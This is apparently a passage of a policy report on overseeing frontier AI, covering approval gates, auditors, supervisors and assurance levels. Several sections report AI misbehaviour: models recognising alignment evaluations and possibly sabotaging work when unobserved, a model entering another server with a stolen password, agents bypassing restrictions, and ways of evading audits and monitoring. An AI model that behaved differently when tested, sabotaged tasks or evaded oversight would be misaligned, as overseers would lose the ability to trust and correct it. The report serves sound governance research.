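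The government has good reason to keep some of the process secret, because developers could train their models to pass its hacking tests if it published them. It could still publish the grounds for stopping a release, the deadlines and the route of appeal, as the FDA does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

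### Does AI meet the conditions for approval?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because of conditions people tend to take for granted. The regulator needs an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure the product's risks, and ways to observe both testing and development.

A drug is mainly a molecule, and every patient in a trial takes the same one, so the regulator can combine their results. An AI product consists of a model, its safeguards and the software around it, and changing any of these can change the risk. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a regulator that approved only the model would have approved both. It would make more sense to approve a model with a specified set of safeguards, much as the FDA approves a drug for a specified use. The regulator would also have to decide which models need approval. Current laws mostly base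 this on the amount of training computation, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger.

AI comes closer to meeting the requirement that firms be identifiable. Only a few American companies can train a frontier model, partly because it costs so much, and a regulator could easily list them. It would have more trouble with the many companies that modify these models or build products on them, which often lack the staff and confidential information to test the models properly. A national gate also wouldn't cover foreign developers, so it could delay access to a dangerous capability only until a developer outside its reach could offer the same thing. In Anthropic's comparison, one of the models that could write the exploit code was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so withdrawing Fable didn't prevent anyone from getting that capability.

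An approval gate needs tests that measure risk, and this is the condition that AI meets least well. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and know how to detect it and estimate its probability. The worst harms from AI have mostly never happened, so nobody can calculate how often to expect them. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to stress tests of financial firms, which are also limited to scenarios that people have already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, official stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

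Even a model that passes every test could also give many harmful responses once it is in use. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from the kinds that users might send, and it refuses them all. They can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 such requests. If users send a million of these requests a year, the model could still comply with nearly 1,000 of them. The true number could be much higher than this estimate, because attackers keep changing their wording until something works and then share it. Drug trials don't have this problem, because future patients won't be trying to make the drug fail.

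The Fable dispute also showed that nobody had agreed how bad a failure has to be. Anthropic says the industry has no common standard for judging the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
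- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily people can find it

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first of these. A regulator could use such scores to set a threshold in advance, but it shouldn't let the companies choose it.

Regulators can observe drug testing fairly well because the sponsor has to send the FDA its plan before the first human trial. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers and never report a result it dislikes. Carpenter and Ezell add that developers may not even document some of their internal tests. Congress could require developers to register important tests before running them, but someone would have to check that they did. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and frontier AI had no comparable workforce.

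It's also hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale, because doctors and insurers would notice. Developers can more easily hide an AI model, although training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could probably detect it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to notify regulators before large training runs. That would reveal a new frontier model, but not later modifications that need little computing power.

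Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI, and argue that regulation helped create many of the conditions that now make drug approval possible. In 1906, Congress let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not approve them first. Premarket review came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962, after the science of clinical trials had improved. Registration and incident reporting could likewise give AI regulators better definitions and data. Countries with strict rules also don't always have to loosen them to compete. Europe once regulated drugs more lightly than the United States, but moved towards the American system.

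This is a good reason to start with lighter rules, but they could take a long time to work. Drug regulation developed over most of a century, and several of its advances followed disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI disasters might be irreversible.

### Models that change after approval

AI companies often update their products weekly or even daily. If a developer released an update every week and each review took 30 days, about four updates would be waiting at any time. Some of them would probably fix safety problems, so an approval gate could keep users on the more dangerous version.

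The FDA's change control plans, which let the agency approve certain future changes in advance, would help with some of these updates, such as Fable's new filter. A plan could have let Anthropic release any filter that blocked all the known jailbreaks at least as reliably as the old one and didn't refuse too many harmless requests. Anthropic could have run the agreed tests and released the filter the same day.

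These plans would work less well when a developer retrains a model to make it more capable, because the developer can't fully predict what the new version will be able to do. If the model gains a dangerous ability, the developer should need a new approval. Small changes can also add up. If each of 12 updates raised a model's score on a hacking test by 5%, the final score would be about 80% higher than the original. The plan should therefore require each new version to be compared with the one the regulator originally examined, as well as with the previous one. Otherwise AI models could drift as cleared medical devices do.

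A plan also can't control people who never agreed to it. Someone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and a business can connect an approved model to new tools that make it more dangerous. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to document planned and foreseeable modifications. If a developer intends to publish the weights, the regulator should probably assume somebody will remove the safeguards, and judge the model without them.

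### Risk before release

After a drug fails its trials, it usually goes unused and does no harm. But a company's staff may use an unreleased AI model to write software, and thieves may steal the model's weights. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should cover some development activities, such as a large training run or the operation of a large data centre.

Another option comes from the FDA's rules, which give it control over a drug before the first human dose. An AI developer could test a new model in isolation without permission, as a drug company can test a molecule on animals. But it would have to notify the regulator before connecting the model to its real systems, and could go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator objected. This rule might have stopped the model in the earlier example from using a stolen password to enter another company's server.

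The main difficulty is deciding when this stage begins. A first human dose is a definite event, whereas developers try out unfinished models throughout training. An engineer who asks an unfinished model to fix a fault in the company's code is both testing it and using it. A practical rule could instead require clearance before a model can change important code, reach the internet or work for long periods without supervision. Developers would strongly resist this, because waiting for clearance would delay their own research as well as their sales.

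The American measures in the summer of 2026 mostly didn't address developers' internal use of their own models. The executive order's 30-day period comes before a developer shares a model with outside partners, but the developer's own staff may have been using it for months by then. The export controls did affect internal use, but they barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models while letting its American employees continue. That distinction makes little sense if the danger comes from the model itself.

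### Products that can recognise a test

A drug can't act differently because it is in a clinical trial, but Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might encourage advanced AI models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. In its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute said that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such an evaluation tests whether a model will do something its developer doesn't want, such as sabotage its work.

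This doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicions. A model might also be just as suspicious during real work, and the test could then still be a good guide to its behaviour. Suspicion is a problem if it is more common in tests than in real work and changes how the model acts.

Suppose a model sabotages 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and none when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during an evaluation, the testers will see sabotage in only 0.4% of cases. They would need about 750 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, compared with 29 if the model never suspected a test. If the model never suspected a test in real use, it would sabotage users' tasks 25 times as often as the evaluation indicated. A drug regulator can reduce the effects of chance by asking for more patients. Running more of these tests would also reduce the effects of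 chance, but the estimate would stay near 0.4% instead of 10%.

Car regulators have had a similar problem. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers helped expose the software by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI would be to check records of a model's real work, so somebody would have to use the model before the regulator had all the evidence it wanted.

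Testers can also study a model's internal activity. If they find activity associated with suspicion of being tested, they can try suppressing it and see whether the model behaves worse. Both methods require much deeper access than sending the model questions, and neither is certain to work.

Test awareness is less of a problem when officials want to know what a model is able to do. Testers can retrain the model to bring out an ability it might otherwise hide, and if it breaks into a system during a test, it has shown that it can, even if it knew it was being tested. A single decision before release works poorly when officials want to know what the model will choose to do. It would be better for them to grant permission in stages, first for limited internal use and then for a few outside customers, and to check the records before each expansion. GPT-5.6's limited release roughly followed this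 approach, although the officials involved were mainly worried about what people would do with the model.

### Objections to licensing as such

Some critics would oppose a gate even if the tests were good and the rules were public. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, written around the time of Altman's Senate testimony, points out that the United States has never had a single regulator for software or computers. It argues that the risks of AI in transport have little in common with those in music, that existing agencies know about most of these fields, and that an agency in charge of every use would end up regulating the whole economy. R Street would rather look at each use separately and fill the gaps in existing rules.

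R Street's objection is persuasive for self-driving cars and medical chatbots. It is less persuasive for a model that can attack any industry's computers, because no existing agency is responsible for an ability that affects every industry. A gate limited to a few very large dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would avoid most of the objection. It would also need fewer tests, and testers know better what to measure for these dangers than for AI's effects on society in general.

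R Street also predicts regulatory capture, because established companies would help write the rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that compliance could be expensive enough to reduce the number of developers. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 40% of a start-up's $50 million but only 0.2% of a large company's $10 billion annual budget. The institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. That would protect competition, but a small company's model could still be dangerous if it was good at hacking, so any exemption should depend on the model's abilities as well as the company's size.

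Another objection is that officials who control the release of AI models could interfere with the models' output. R Street worries about this because people use AI to produce and find speech, and Cato fears political retaliation. But this became a weaker reason to leave the law as it is in the summer of 2026, when the administration kept Fable off the market for more than two weeks without any licensing law and Anthropic had to negotiate its return in private. Cato now wants Congress to set up a regime with clear criteria that cover only significant risks, and with legal checks on the officials who apply them.

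## Should private auditors or government supervisors examine AI developers?

Requiring approval leaves open who should gather the evidence, some of which appears only while a company is using a model internally or after it has started selling it. The FRONTIER Act would have private firms do most of the examining, while the SAFE AI Act would give that work to government evaluators. Supporters of the two approaches agree more than one might expect, especially about how much an examiner needs to see.

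### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, either companies or non-profits, to examine AI developers under government oversight. Auditors would check a developer's claims against evidence and judge its conduct against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. For example, a developer might say that it tested a model's knowledge of bioweapons before release and that its safety team could have delayed the launch. An auditor would rerun some of the tests, read the records of the launch decision, and ask the safety team whether anyone had pressured them.

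Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with new kinds of model. They also worry about concentrating power in governments, which already write the rules for AI, enforce them and decide national security policy. They would therefore have institutions with different incentives and weaknesses do the examining. The dispute over Fable strengthens this argument, because no independent body had the standing to settle it.

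However, the paper proposes a non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB rather than a purely private system. The overseer would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. That would be a better check than the PCAOB's inspections, which rely on the first auditor's working papers. To reduce the risk of capture, many of the overseer's board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could share the power to appoint them.

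Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the developer. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the well-guarded public model, while staff use a riskier version with wider permissions.
- The company changes the system after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or connecting the model to a new tool.
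- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when software splits the job into many innocent-looking steps.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the weights aren't. A thief who copies the weights can use the model without any of the product's safeguards.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors would study the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. For instance, if nobody can account for how a large share of the company's chips were used, the company may have trained a model that it never mentioned. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, similarly argue that laws should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. Both also contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so their argument isn't independent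 support.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A three-week test shouldn't produce the same certificate as a three-year investigation, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor might conclude | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Deliberate concealment; company practice that differs from the documents |
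| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety documents; staff in several departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
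| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up; surprise inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has been trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

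An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her, which a financial auditor can't do because her opinion covers fraud as well as error. So even if every leading developer passed an AAL-2 audit, the public would have weaker assurance about AI safety than shareholders already have about company accounts. These audits could still catch careless testing, selective reporting of results, and safety policies that nobody follows.

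In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 audits could be ready by the middle of the year. METR's work that year on AI agents inside several companies was a partial step towards such audits, but it focused on particular risks rather than whole companies.

### Why the top two levels aren't ready

The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon. It identified three unsolved problems.

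The hardest thing for an auditor at these levels to establish is that the company has left nothing important out. Small actions can matter a great deal. An engineer can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Records of computing use help, but they have to be nearly complete. Suppose a developer's chips could have performed 10^27 calculations in a year, and its records account for 98% of them. The missing 2% is enough for a training run of 2 × 10^25 calculations, twice the EU's threshold for a model that poses systemic risk.

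Another problem is that the information that would reassure an auditor is often what a thief most wants to steal. Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually help. They let a company prove a statement about its data, such as that it excluded certain material from training, without revealing the data. They currently take too much computing to be practical for frontier models.

Audit findings can also become outdated quickly, so the top levels require continuous monitoring. One option is a data diode, a device that sends agreed information out of a data centre and physically can't let anything in. An auditor could use it to confirm that the chips are still running an approved model and haven't started training a new one.

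Brundage and colleagues also suggest simpler methods, such as paying employees who reveal hidden computing and embedding auditors in the company with at least as much access as its staff. An embedded private auditor with authority to examine anything would work much like a bank supervisor, so the main disagreement at the higher levels is about who should employ the examiner and what she can order the company to do.

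### The case for government supervisors

Wills would have Congress ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin by reviewing regular reports on the developer's work and its safety tests. They could then ask for more documents and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices between companies. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

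This would let officials learn about the industry before writing detailed rules, which may not stay useful for long. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a rule that took two years to write would be six or seven major releases out of date before it took effect.

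Supervision is also harder to game than a fixed test. A developer that must report its score on the same 500 questions every year can train its models to do well on them. It can't prepare as easily for a supervisor who might ask for last month's log of every time an AI agent tried to bypass a restriction.

The strongest argument for government supervisors is that some risks arise between releases, when tests timed for a launch are no help. For instance, a model a company uses internally could sabotage the development of its successor. Supervisors could learn about a new capability while it was still secret and monitor how the company was using it.

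The most intensive version of this idea is dedicated continuous supervision, in which each company has a permanent team that constantly receives information about it. The team wouldn't necessarily need to work on site, since it could read most of the material remotely. It might look at models' written reasoning, logs with customers' identities removed, and tests of models without their safeguards. It would start by checking how the developer manages risk, and would repeat a safety test itself if a result looked suspicious. It would rarely need to see the training algorithms, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

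Supervisors would still depend on the company to sort much of this information. Executives can also avoid leaving a record by talking privately in person. Private auditors face the same problems, and most would have less time and weaker legal powers to overcome them.

Wills acknowledges that supervisors could act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure what the law requires, or hold up useful products. In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts supervision only where it could achieve its purpose, no other kind of regulation could, and the purpose is important enough to justify the risks of giving officials discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. The claim that no other kind of regulation would work is the hardest to establish, because nobody has yet tried private auditing of AI developers with a strong legal right of access.

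### How many supervisors would it take?

The Federal Reserve has assigned about 15 to 20 people to each of the largest American banking groups. If three to six US companies are at the AI frontier, the same arrangement would need 45 to 120 supervisors. If each cost $500,000 a year, including computing and office space, the total would be $22.5 million to $60 million a year. Khan reports that an early draft of the bill by Obernolte and Trahan implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, so a team of this size looks affordable.

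Stein and colleagues think that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States could need hundreds of people to audit AI. They took the number of officials who do similar work in other industries and adjusted it to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion. The results varied enormously:

| Existing regime | Officials involved | Equivalent for AI |
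|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |

They call these rough first estimates and acknowledge that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. If the same five companies doubled their sales, this method would double the number of officials, although there would be no more companies to examine.

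The two estimates also cover different work. Stein and colleagues suggest that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Examining four threats at once, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and theft of model weights, could then occupy 48 people at each company, or 144 to 288 across three to six companies. A team of 15 to 20 could follow what a developer was doing and decide what to investigate, but would probably need outside specialists for the most demanding tests.

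### Which audits need a public body?

Stein and colleagues used their nine case studies to see when governments do the examining themselves and when they leave it to private firms. For aircraft, public officials help to write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and officials mainly check those bodies. The paper turns this pattern into a three-step method for choosing an auditor:

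1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risk is poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or the company's claims are expensive to verify. Critical audits need an examiner who is independent of the company.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. If there are thousands of products to check, a public body will struggle to examine every one.
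3. Choose the kind of auditor that best fits the first two answers.

For AI, the method leads to a division of labour:

| Kind of audit | Example | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Can the safety committee really delay a release? | Private auditors, under public oversight |
| Security | Could an intruder reach the weights? | Mostly private auditors, under public oversight |
| Black-box model tests | How does the model score on a standard set of questions? | Often private auditors |
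| Grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks | What does the model know about nerve agents once someone removes its safeguards? | A public body, or specialists it appoints |

Dividing the work between private auditors and government supervisors is more useful than giving all of it to either. Accounting firms and security consultants already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. A public body is better suited to run tests that reveal how to get dangerous information out of a model, because few people should see the results. The small number of developers also makes it practical for a public body to do this testing directly.

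The evidence for the division is fairly weak, however, because the study didn't measure whether existing regimes work. It assumes a regime will be effective if the examiner suits the industry's conditions. Government is formally very involved in overseeing aviation, yet Brundage and colleagues blame the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on letting the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

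Stein and colleagues say that policymakers should involve the public body directly if they agree that AI's risks are severe and poorly understood. If the risks proved mild and the tests became routine, private firms could take over more of the work, as they have in some of the other industries.

Brundage and colleagues would allow private auditors white-box access, which is the clearest difference between the two papers. But they think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, partly because auditors would need national security information.

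### Who pays the examiner?

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more honest under a package of changes that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. Brundage and colleagues don't think that banning fees that depend on the result would be enough for AI, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the developer. They discuss several possible sources:

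- **Insurers** lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have reason to want an accurate audit. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one that would be ten times worse.
- **A regulator** could collect a fee from each developer and use it to pay auditors. A levy of 0.01% on a developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $5 million a year, which might cover an AAL-3 audit. This comes closest to the arrangement in Gujarat, especially if the regulator also assigned the auditors.
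- **Large customers**, such as hospitals, could contribute. They would mainly care about the product they were buying, and less about what the developer did with its unreleased models.
- **An industry body** could run a common fund, but the developers might end up controlling it.

The paper doesn't choose between these options because there is little evidence about how well they work. It called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but under the White House accord, companies will still choose the auditors they hire.

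Having so few potential clients makes it harder for an auditor of AI developers to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm with equally large clients would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers in the United States. The firm could earn other revenue by auditing different kinds of company, but it shouldn't sell consulting to the developers it audits, as Andersen did with Enron.

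Khan questions whether a private market is necessary when there are so few developers. The US government relies on private assessors to check the security of cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to examine. With only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster to set up and easier to keep independent. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, so a mixture of public and private examiners would also be reasonable.

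A developer can lobby the politicians who set a government supervisor's budget and appoint her superiors, even though it can't dismiss her itself. An auditor paid from a protected levy could be more independent of both the developer and the government.

Companies might also volunteer for private examination in return for legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that opt in, and that these developers get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The public would lose part of its right to sue. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad legal shield in return for a shallow audit would be worse than nothing for almost everyone.

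### Who knows enough to do it?

Private auditors and government supervisors need the same scarce specialists. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, which is good evidence that governments can hire such people.

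Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea of independent verification organisations, thinks a private market would attract more of them. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she argues that paying CAISI to run the tests wouldn't be enough, because adequate tests don't exist yet. If developers had to hire licensed verifiers, investors would have a reason to fund better ways to measure risk.

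This is plausible, but investors fund what customers want, and a developer may want the quickest and cheapest test that satisfies the law. The market would therefore produce better science only if the licensing authority rejected poor tests. The authority would need its own experts to recognise them, so private verification can't fully replace expertise in government.

Government agencies will usually pay less than the companies they examine. Wills hopes some people will accept lower pay for a chance to serve the public and make important decisions. Khan points out that special hiring powers can speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap. Khan also thinks people will almost unavoidably move back and forth between the leading companies and the agency, because much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside those companies. The agency would need cooling-off periods and rules about who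 can work on which company.

Many experts who could work as private auditors own shares in AI developers, and excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. They also suggest training academic researchers to audit part-time, which could add people with no financial stake in the industry.

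The shortage of qualified people is a good reason not to build two complete systems. Assigning 20 supervisors and 20 private auditors to each of six developers would take 240 people, a large part of the pool that existed in early 2026. Supervisors could save effort by relying on private audits for routine matters and repeating a few of them as a check.

### Could an examiner leak the model?

Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. Every examiner with deep access gives thieves another target. A private auditor might work for several rivals and let one company's methods influence her advice to another, even without meaning to. A government agency would collect sensitive information about the whole industry in one place, which would make it attractive to foreign spies.

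The best protection is to let examiners use the material without taking it away. They could run white-box tests at the developer's offices, work on computers that record what they do, and divide the most sensitive documents among several people. Similarly, companies considering a merger often let a small, isolated team see confidential information that the rest of the buyer's staff can't.

Examiners also need some secrecy, so that a developer can't train its next model to pass their tests. In a pilot, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used PySyft software and specially protected chips to run evaluations that kept each side's material private. The pilot tested only small models that weren't in commercial use, and evaluating a frontier model this way would require much more efficient methods.

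Security is a poor reason to keep an examiner out, though it is a good reason to control how she works, because the developer's own engineers already use the weights and any of them could also steal something or make a mistake. A developer could easily use security as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat a refusal without good reason as evidence against the company, and that someone independent settle disputes quickly. A supervisor with legal powers could instead order the company to cooperate.

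### There is no capital ratio for AI

A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, such as 7% of its risk-weighted assets. AI has no equivalent number, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

A private auditor needs a standard to audit against. A developer's own safety framework may be undemanding, and Brundage and colleagues add that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

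A supervisor could use her own judgement, but developers would find her decisions hard to predict or challenge. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, and that OpenAI's proposed framework would have the government and developers work out measurements together. Whoever defines the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous. Even simpler definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and by June 2026 officials still hadn't settled which incidents counted.

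Bank supervisors also lack a legal definition of how safe a bank must be, as Tarullo points out, but they can at least use capital ratios. A single number for AI risk could be falsely reassuring, as Silicon Valley Bank's healthy ratios were, especially if developers trained their models to improve that number.

Examiners can also test whether particular safeguards work without measuring the total risk. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches 95% of harmful actions by its AI agents. An examiner could secretly plant 100 such actions and count how many the system catches. If it caught only 80, the claim would almost certainly be false for actions of that kind, because a system that caught 95% would almost never miss 20 out of 100. The test would show how much the company could rely on its monitoring, but not how likely the agents were to cause harm in the first place.

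Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield wants CAISI to set this standard with national security agencies and outside experts, and wants private verifiers to test whether companies meet it. That division of work seems right, because many of the people a catastrophe would harm aren't customers of the developer or the auditor.

### What a developer's own auditors could add

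Large companies commonly have an internal audit team, which checks how well the company manages its risks and reports to the board of directors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends one for AI developers. The executive in charge of risk tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that assessment. Without internal audit, board members, who work part-time, depend heavily on what executives choose to tell them.

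An internal auditor could ask why the company had not tested for a particular dangerous ability, or sit in on the meeting where researchers facing a launch deadline decide how to interpret a worrying result. She could check whether the company would keep a promise to pause development, and employees could bring concerns to her without going through their managers. In an updated version of the paper, Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit team in 2024. The EU's code of practice now requires companies that sign it to assign someone to check their risk management and report to the board, but lets them decide how to arrange this.

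Gomez and colleagues divide AI audits into audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of access controls, monitoring and decision-making stay accurate for longer. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists, partly because the head can control how much each specialist sees.

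Internal audit can't replace an outside examiner. Because internal audit slows development, executives have a reason to weaken it, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture it. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

Internal audit could make an outside examiner much more effective. A supervisory team of 20 can't check everything at a large developer, but it could read 30 internal audit reports and repeat the work behind three of them. Matching results would let the team rely more on the other reports, and discrepancies would show it where to look next. The examiner might need to keep the reports confidential, because internal auditors may write less frankly if they expect their criticism to become public.

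The internal safety teams that six companies promised under the White House accord won't be internal audit in Schuett's sense if they report to executives who also want the next model to launch on time.
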